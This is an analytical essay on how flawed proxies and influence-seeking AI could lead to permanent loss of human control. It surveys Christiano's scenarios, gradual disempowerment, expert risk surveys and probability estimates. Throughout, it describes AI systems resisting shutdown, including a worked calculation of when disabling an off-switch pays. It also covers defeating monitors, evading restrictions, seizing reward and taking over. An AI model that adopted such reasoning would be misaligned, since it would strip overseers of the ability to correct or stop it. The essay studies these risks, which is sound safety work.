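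Christiano does not know how often this would happen. One reason to worry is that influence is useful for a great many goals, while the engineers intended only one narrow goal. One reason for reassurance is that training proceeds in small steps, so a model may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. But he expects models to reach that level eventually. If they have still learned the goal imperfectly by then, a little more influence-seeking could raise their score as much as learning the goal slightly better. Kulveit suggested in the comments that influence-seeking might take more computation than doing the task. If so, engineers could partly suppress it by rewarding models for using less computation.

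AI systems that seek influence would be hard to remove. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Monitoring works only while the monitor can outthink the system it monitors. Once only another AI system can do that, the monitor will have been trained in the same kind of way and may also seek influence.

In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems behave usefully at first. The danger begins once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. An influence-seeking system may then expect to gain more from a collapse than from continued good behaviour. A war or cyberattack makes a few systems fail, the disruption pushes others into conditions their training didn't cover, and the failures spread. He also describes a quieter version, in which generals one day issue an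 order that is not carried out.

The researcher Richard Ngo doubted that such a collapse would happen. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police one another. He wrote that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make such an event likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that strong coordination may not be necessary, since many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without coordinating much. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult among systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries. After rereading the essay, he lowered his confidence in the scenario, partly because the essay leaves unclear whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for the collapse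 to be irreversible.

Better measurement would fix the slow failure, because the systems involved pursue the scores people gave them. The failure in Part II would remain, since a system can score perfectly on a perfect measure and still have a different goal.

### The case that proxies need help

The news site Vox described the slow failure as human irrelevance, followed by a breakdown of society in which machines keep giving advice. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman blamed Christiano's phrasing for this reading. He argued that every effective army would be robotic by that stage. In his view, AI systems would end up controlling or creating military force that people could not overcome, and would use it to take what people owned, whether the systems had bad proxies or sought influence. Shulman thought readers needed to know this to understand how the story ends.

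Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about the end state, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he placed robot armies in Part II, and did not expect them to be a short-term concern if the only problem was specifying goals. He wrote that people should worry about AI killing everyone only because of "inner alignment / optimization daemons".

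*Inner alignment* is the match between the goal a system ends up with and the objective engineers trained it on. The usual example of a mismatch is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. An *optimization daemon* is an optimizer that arises inside another optimization process and pursues its own goal, as the paperclip system does inside its training. In the slow failure, systems are inner aligned, and the problem is the objective they were trained on.

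Shulman was not satisfied, and quoted Christiano's earlier description of an AI system that is scored on video of the results. Such a system could tamper with the camera, or put a copy of itself on an outside server to help, with no goal beyond a good score. Christiano replied that he was describing the failures he considered most probable, in which people had solved enough of the problem to avoid anything so overt for a long time. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year of calendar time, but said the slow failure was the last period in which people could have changed the outcome. He wrote that if someone has built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun by 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048.

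Both therefore expected AI to end up able to coerce people. They differed mainly over which part of the story deserved attention. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, questioned whether the takeover would need an army. She could imagine AI gaining control mostly by persuasion and eliminating people afterwards, possibly through "voluntary" euthanasia that they did not understand.

In a later remark, which a reader copied into the same discussion, Christiano classed catastrophic versions of the slow failure under "misaligned power-seeking", which he called "the main way the problem is locked in". So Christiano, who wrote the best-known account of a catastrophe caused by proxies, doesn't think proxies alone would make it permanent.

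Clarke describes two forms of his fifth mechanism for lock-in, opposition from the AI systems themselves. In one, no system fights reform, but the figures look so good that people seldom see a need for it. In the other, the systems seek influence to block reform because it would lower their scores. Suppose a police system has raised people's reported sense of security by hiding its failures. Switching it off would lower that figure, so the system has a reason to prevent the shutdown. A sufficiently general system could divide the public's attention between many issues, cut funding for research on AI that pursues hard-to-measure goals, or undermine opposition leaders.

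Without that second form, it is hard to explain why the catastrophe would be permanent, since people who depend on AI could still retrain it. YouTube, for example, originally built its recommendation system to maximize clicks and later changed it to learn from what users said they valued. But the comparison holds only if people can still identify the fault.

### The case that competition is enough

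Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking". In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Human work and wants therefore drive most of the economy. If AI takes over the work, both figures could fall without anyone planning it. Regulation adds to the pressure to automate, because employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for people but have few such obligations for AI systems. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, and the resulting shortage of trained workers would give employers another reason to automate.

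*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through small decisions that each save time or money. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI just to keep up, until removing it from essential infrastructure would risk collapse. Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams produce work that departs from human values but is faster or cheaper, the market will favour it, even though every team still includes people.

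Extinction could be a side effect of how the economy uses resources. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or that the economy might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Suppose a farm can pay $300 a year to rent an acre and a data centre can pay $3,000. The owner rents to the data centre without intending to harm anyone. If enough owners do the same, food becomes scarce and its price rises, so farms can afford to bid more for land. This correction fails if hungry people have lost their income and nobody chooses to support them, so the outcome depends on who owns the machines and whether governments redistribute the proceeds.

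Whether this account involves influence-seeking systems depends on what counts as a system. Christiano wrote that his concern in Part II applies whether sophisticated reasoning takes place in one computer or across a whole economy of interacting agents. Companies that reinvest their profits and acquire their rivals come to control more of the economy than companies that don't. If machines run these companies entirely, each company is arguably an AI system that competition has selected for gaining resources, even if every model inside it only does its assigned job. On that reading, gradual disempowerment does involve influence-seeking systems, but no individual model seeks power, so engineers could inspect every model in such a company and find nothing wrong.

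### When a proxy gives a reason to resist

A system could also start by optimizing a proxy and come to seek influence because the proxy rewards it. *Extinction Risks from AI* sets out the usual argument for extinction risk in four premises, without endorsing them. The first is that people will specify their values imperfectly. The second is that an imperfect goal gives a system reason to disrupt its environment, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. The third is that this disruption, taken to the extreme, kills people, who need that environment to live. The fourth is that restrictions will not contain a sufficiently powerful system.

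Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the last premise with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone outside to act on its behalf, build a second robot that the instruction doesn't cover, or damage its own cameras so that it can't detect the line. Their robot already seeks power, so the example shows how restrictions might fail, but not why a system built to raise a score would try to escape them.

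The third premise contains two routes to extinction, and only the second involves influence-seeking. A system may use up what people need, as in the farmland case. Or it may kill people first because it expects them to object. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to executing a criminal, which takes fewer resources than keeping one in jail. A system that killed people for this reason would be treating them as opponents, so it would no longer be non-adversarial.

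How soon a proxy gives a system reason to oppose its overseers depends heavily on how long the score runs. Suppose a system adds one point to its score each day, and its owners plan to switch it off in 30 days. It could try today to disable the switch, which would cost it five points. The attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and if it fails, the owners switch the system off at once. If the score counts points for T days, the attempt is worth

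0.1T − 5

points on average, compared with 30 for leaving the switch alone. It pays only if T is more than 350 days. A system with a monthly score has nothing to gain, while one with a five-year score can expect about 178 points from trying. Greater ability shortens the period. With a 50 percent chance of success, the attempt pays whenever the score runs for more than 70 days.

A system's reasons to resist correction also depend on how its score is defined. If the score is a company's total profit, regardless of which system earns it, a system has no reason to resist being replaced by another that is equally good at making money. But it would still have a reason to resist owners who wanted to pursue something other than profit, which is the correction people would most need to make.

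The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of when an AI system would seek power in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. The system must make plans that take the benefits of power into account and carry them out consistently. It must care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. And seeking power must be better, all things considered, than the system's best alternative. Carlsmith thinks people too often skip this last condition by appealing to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with a very wide range of goals. Power's usefulness gives a system some incentive to seek it, but other incentives may outweigh that one. An employee who could steal $10 million may still decline because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or fears prison.

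Carlsmith expects that developers will, by default, build systems that meet the conditions on planning and caring about results, because customers want AI that can run a company or manage a pension for years. He is less sure about the last condition. Researchers have used theorems to try to state precisely why AI agents would seek power, but Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much these theorems establish.

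Under Carlsmith's framework, a system that pursues only its score has nothing like an employee's conscience to restrain it, unless the score happens to penalize lying and theft. It is restrained mainly by the chance of failure and by whatever score it can earn by behaving. Developers can influence both, by making resistance hard and by scoring the system on tasks it can complete without extra power. These protections weaken as systems grow stronger. The chance of failure would do little to deter a system that could take over easily and in many different ways.

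Early experiments offer some evidence that a system can resist its overseers without seeking power for its own sake. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several of thirteen language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one such test and attributed the behaviour of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first. These models were easy to correct, but newer ones have since superseded them all, and the tests took place in an artificial setting where the conflict was obvious.

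Clarke thinks the prospects are much better if AI consists of many limited services, each with a small task, a fixed budget and a deadline. Vanessa Kosoy replied that market incentives will push AI beyond such services. A company or an army gains a great deal from a system that can plan far ahead in an open-ended world, so each has a reason to deploy one, even if the systems eventually ruin everybody.

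A small task is also not enough without the budget and the deadline. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* distinguishes the objective of acquiring resources from objectives for which resources are merely useful. In the discussion there, someone imagined a system whose only aim is to gather strawberries on one small farm. If it wanted to be sure that nothing could ever interfere, dismantling planets might still be useful, for instance to build weapons against possible aliens.

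Christiano was mainly worried about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system through selection, and much less about systems that reason their way from a given goal to influence. He said this in reply to the commenter John Maxwell, who had raised the example of an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. Maxwell asked why, if influence were so useful, the system did not race properly so that its makers would trust it and leave the game running. He thought that even a system with a far more detailed model of the world would have no reason to manipulate people outside the game.

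*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) connects the two routes by hypothesizing that systems which understand their situation will first exploit errors in their reward, then learn goals that apply far beyond their training tasks, and finally seek power to achieve them. If that is right, flawed proxies would help produce the influence-seeking systems of Part II. Nobody has shown that the last step follows reliably from the first, and many systems may go no further than exploiting reward errors.

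### Four test cases

AI can gain influence in three ways. Influence is *sought* if a system acts to gain it because it predicts that influence will help it. It is *selected for* if training or competition keeps behaviour that brings more influence, whether or not the system plans for it. It is *incidental* if it is a by-product that affects neither the system's choices nor which behaviours are kept.

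Clarke cites Stuart Russell's claim that people with extreme views are more predictable, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks can do better by making its users more extreme. Suppose a user clicks on 60 percent of sports posts and 50 percent of angry political ones, but a month of the political posts would raise that second figure to 80 percent. A feed scored on each day's clicks shows sports. If it shows political posts and they change someone's tastes, that influence is incidental. But at one post a day, political posts bring more clicks in total after 45 days, and about 283 over a year compared with 219 for sports. If the company tests many versions of the feed and keeps the one with the most clicks over a year, it selects for influence over tastes, even though no version was planning to influence anyone.

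This influence is real, but the company can change the feed's ranking whenever it likes. The feed would seek influence only if it also began to shape what its own engineers or regulators believed in order to prevent such a change.

Clarke imagines a police AI with limited resources whose task is to minimize the number of complaints by the end of the day. It might offer better protection to people who don't file complaints. It would not pay for an advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless, because that would take too long to work. Training here selects for influence over the public because it keeps whatever stops people from complaining. Complaints are also one way a city learns that its police are failing, so the system weakens its own oversight without needing any concept of oversight.

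If the score covered ten years, the advertising campaign would become worthwhile, and so would preventing the city from changing the system. The system would then seek influence. Part II includes a law enforcement system that reaches this stage and starts seizing resources to defend itself when people discover its misconduct and try to shut it down.

An AI system that aims to raise a company's profit over many years may spend money on persuading legislators to pass a law that would help. That is seeking influence, even if it is legal and the company's owners approve. Profit is also an unusual proxy because it is itself command over resources. In Clarke's terms, pursuing profit comes close to having resource acquisition as the objective, so we don't need to assume that the system learns along the way that power is useful.

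Such lobbying is not always adversarial. If the executives choose the target and can stop the campaign, the system is their tool and the power it gains is theirs. The lobbying becomes adversarial if the system expects regulators to inspect or replace it and therefore opposes a law that would let them. The two campaigns could look much the same from outside, since executives have often opposed inspections too.

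An AI system might raise its score by altering its own sensors. Suppose a warehouse scores its cooling system on a thermometer reading, and the system uses a robot arm to move the thermometer to the coldest shelf. The reading is now perfect, while the food elsewhere slowly spoils. The system has not yet gained power over anyone, and the loss of accurate information is only a side effect. It might do nothing further. AI researchers call this kind of behaviour *wireheading*, and in its simplest form it makes a system more useless than dangerous.

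A system that is maximizing the total of all its future readings has a reason to stop people from moving the thermometer back. Kovařík and colleagues write that a wireheading system might try to survive for as long as possible, or run many copies of itself, and might transform the Earth to do so. A review by the French AI safety centre CeSIA summarizes a 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues as reaching a similar conclusion, that an advanced AI would try to take control of its own reward, with catastrophic consequences. Such a system would seek influence on a very large scale, even though its only goal was a number. Christiano's patched-reward story ends this way too. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of how pursuing a pure proxy can give a system a reason to disempower people, but the system must be able to predict the repair, value readings long afterwards, and have a good chance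 of succeeding.

### Three answers

Christiano later held that a permanent catastrophe needs influence-seeking AI. This view depends on the fifth premise, permanence. If nothing opposes correction, people have unlimited chances to notice the problem and fix it, and they need to succeed only once. The argument fails if people permanently lose the understanding they need to do this, or if the machine economy starves them without any system aiming to.

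A more moderate view is that proxies can do the damage without influence-seeking, but influence-seeking makes the damage faster and harder to reverse. Clarke's essay fits this view best, since dependence and misleading figures hold back reform before any system resists it. This view depends most on the fourth premise, failed correction. The police AI shows how a system can weaken oversight just by reducing complaints, and the cooling system shows how scoring over a longer period could turn the same behaviour into active resistance. This is the best supported of the three answers for a long but temporary loss of control. It is weaker for a permanent loss, because the most convincing reason people would never regain control is that something powerful is trying to stop them.

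Kulveit and colleagues hold that the story doesn't need any AI system to seek influence. Their argument depends on the third premise, reach. AI has to replace people so thoroughly that firms and governments no longer need them anywhere, and every group that keeps people in charge has to lose to groups that don't. If one large country held out, its people would still have the skills and resources to help others regain control. Rivals might outcompete that country, but no AI system in this account would have a reason to single it out and destroy it.

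## How likely researchers think this route is

Those three answers imply very different probabilities, but published estimates rarely separate a catastrophe caused by flawed proxies from one caused by power-seeking AI. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 commentary, describes an earlier survey in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, while ordinary technical researchers gave about 7 percent. Figures like these cover every route. They also depend heavily on who answers, since people who think the subject is silly may not reply.

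### Safety researchers in 2020

One survey did cover Part I of *What failure looks like* separately. Clarke, Carlier and their colleague Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. The five were Part I, Part II, war, deliberate misuse, and a sudden takeover by a single hostile system, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Respondents also had an option for other scenarios.

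The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for other scenarios it was 20 percent. Respondents therefore rated Part I about as likely as the takeover scenario that had dominated discussion until a few years before. The means for the five were between 15 and 18 percent, close to the 16.7 percent that each would get from an equal split among six options.

That evenness comes from averaging the answers of people who disagreed. Most respondents (89 percent) gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10 percent or less, yet every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). Clarke and colleagues considered this disagreement and uncertainty their main result.

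The figures are also shares of the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI, which the survey did not ask respondents to estimate. Someone who thinks that risk is 10 percent, and who accepts the median share, would give Part I a probability of 1 to 1.25 percent. Someone who starts from 50 percent would give it 5 to 6 percent. In a large survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. That estimate should not be multiplied by the share for Part I, because the two surveys questioned different people about different events, and Part I does not require human extinction.

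The survey described Part I as AI systems pursuing easy-to-measure goals, so that people "permanently lose some influence over the future", and excluded cases in which Part II or the sudden takeover also happened. A respondent who agreed with Christiano that influence-seeking AI makes the slow failure permanent would have had to count most such catastrophes under Part II. The exclusion suits the question of whether proxies alone can cause a catastrophe, but it makes the resulting share a poor measure of how much proxies contribute to other kinds of catastrophe.

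The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was also very broad, covering any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A nuclear war in 2050 would count if a well-aligned AI system could have prevented it. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. Including them leaves a smaller share for Part I.

The survey is more than six years old. Respondents answered it before Christiano and Critch published their 2021 stories, and long before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. It is good evidence that safety researchers took the slow failure seriously in 2020, but weak evidence of what they think now.

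### Loss of human agency in the Delphi study

A much larger and more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers a related risk. It reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

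One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people could feel disempowered, become unable to shape a fulfilling life, or lose mental abilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 of them listed this one among their areas of expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

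Even with such efforts, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was above 5 percent for all 24 risks. It was above 10 percent for only five, which did not include loss of agency, so the average for loss of agency was between 5 and 10 percent.

That is a high number for a five-year period, but "catastrophic" here means something far milder than "existential". More than a million deaths would qualify, which is about one person in 8,000. So would a financial loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a large enough financial loss counted even if nobody died. The harm did not have to be permanent, although a few of the examples, such as "authoritarian lock-in", would be hard to reverse.

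The threshold can greatly change the estimate. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Part of that gap probably arises because specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

In their written comments, experts described very different concerns. One gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, or 5 percent with mitigations, and mentioned gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. Another feared a rise in suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support. A third chose loss of agency as a top concern because the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years, even if the outcomes came later. Only the first and third concerns resemble the route discussed here, and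 a forecast that stops in 2030 would barely capture the third.

The study could also understate the risk of a slow failure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a cyberattack crossing a severity threshold than a gradual social change doing so. People could lose influence while their society grows richer, with no deaths or financial losses to count.

Proxies might also do harm that falls outside this category. A system that exploits errors in its reward falls under misalignment, companies that release unsafe products to beat rivals fall under competitive dynamics, and networks of AI systems that fail together fall under multi-agent risks. Adding up the figures for these categories would count the same disaster several times. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions that the probabilities are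 not independent and should not be combined into one figure.

### Davidson's ratio

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though engineers have solved alignment are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". He had spent a couple of days on the subject and labelled his notes "very rough".

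Davidson's guess is a ratio, so converting it to a probability requires estimates of the risks he used for comparison. Suppose extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misalignment each have a 10 percent chance, and never occur together. Disempowerment of everyone with alignment solved would then have a 1 percent chance if Davidson meant it was ten times less likely than either risk, or a 2 percent chance if he meant ten times less likely than the two combined. If each risk had a 1 percent chance instead, the results would be 0.1 or 0.2 percent.

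The ratio also covers only the proxies that remain once alignment is solved, which are the ones that institutions pursue, such as profit and state power. A system that faithfully maximizes a badly chosen training score, as in Christiano's stories, would probably count as misaligned, which puts it on the other side of Davidson's comparison. Davidson's guess can be consistent with the 2020 survey, where respondents rated Part I about as likely as its rivals, because the survey's version of Part I did not assume that anyone had solved alignment.

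### Multiplying the premises

Another approach is to estimate the five premises (gap, strength, reach, failed correction and permanence) and multiply. If each has a probability of 0.8, the product is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the overall probability is about 0.33. If each has a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.03. Either figure is a defensible answer to a vague question about the future, but the results differ tenfold.

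The multiplication is valid only if each figure after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. With a vertical bar for "given that", the calculation is

P(gap) × P(strength | gap) × P(reach | gap, strength) × P(failed correction | first three) × P(permanence | first four).

The last factor, for example, should be the chance that the harm is permanent if flawed proxies already run most of the economy and the state, and attempts to correct them have already failed. Someone might put that chance at 40 percent, yet give only 5 percent when considering permanence by itself, because most harm that software does to society is reversible. With the other four factors at 0.8, using 5 percent instead of 40 lowers the total from about 16 percent to about 2 percent.

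The later figures rise mainly because of shared causes. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that competition, the replacement of human labour and market concentration may keep several risks high even when people try to reduce them. Competition could affect all five premises, from the choice of quick and cheap measures to the difficulty of going back later. Saeri and colleagues worry that it could weaken AI developers and their regulators at the same time, when each is supposed to make up for the other's failures.

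Suppose there is an even chance that competition over AI will be fierce or mild. If it is fierce, each premise has a probability of 0.9, and if it is mild, each has a probability of 0.1. Averaged over the two cases, every premise has a probability of 0.5, and someone who multiplied those averages would get 3 percent. The correct answer is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30,

or almost ten times as much. If the first premise turns out to be true, competition is probably fierce, so the second becomes more likely as well. The correct factors are 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. The effect is smaller when the shared cause is weaker. With 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the answer is about 9 percent.

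Dependence between the steps can also lower the overall probability. For example, early scandals might frighten governments into acting. If this reduced the probability of failed correction from 0.5 to 0.2 and the others stayed at 0.5, the product would fall from about 3 percent to just over 1 percent.

### The number of steps

The number of steps can distort an estimate even when every probability is conditioned on the earlier steps. Suppose someone gives reach a probability of 0.8, and a critic splits it into four parts: AI runs most of the economy, then the state, then the armed forces, and all of them rely on flawed proxies at once. The four conditional probabilities would have to average about 0.95 to match the original estimate, but many people hesitate to go that high on an uncertain subject. If they give each part 0.8 because it seems likely but not certain, reach falls to 0.41 and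 the whole product falls from 0.33 to 0.17, without any new evidence about AI.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein analyse the danger from AI in general using two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will destroy humanity if they do. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 0.8 would get 0.64 from that argument and 0.33 from one with five premises. The two arguments concern different claims, but much of the gap between those figures comes from the number of premises.

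A long list of steps can also leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. For example, a reader might reject the strength step because they think no single AI system will ever optimize very hard, and forget that in gradual disempowerment much of the optimization comes from competition.

The opposite bias appears when someone lists separate routes to catastrophe and combines their probabilities. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give about a 40 percent chance of at least one, and it is easy to assign 5 percent to something that merely sounds possible. Splitting a claim into steps has an advantage over both this method and a single overall guess, because a vivid story can seem likely until someone has to defend its weakest step. It makes sense to divide the question in several ways and to distrust any answer that only one of them supports.

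### What the figures can support

No such catastrophe has happened, so these numbers all summarize people's beliefs rather than a record of past cases. They cannot establish whether the chance is nearer 0.1 percent or 10 percent. For example, a forecaster could reach 12 percent for this route by assigning every premise a probability of 0.65, but an error of 0.15 in each would change the forecast to 3 percent or 33 percent.

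The separate probabilities are more useful for finding out where two people disagree. Their product can't be larger than the smallest of them, so anyone who sees at most a 5 percent chance that people could never recover, even after everything else has gone wrong, has to put the whole route at 5 percent or less. Someone who wants to change that person's mind would have to explain why recovery would be impossible, and would achieve little by arguing about chatbots or the theory of proxies.

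Proving a premise and refuting one also have unequal effects on the product. If every premise has a probability of 0.5, proving one only doubles the product, from about 3 to about 6 percent, while refuting one reduces it to zero.
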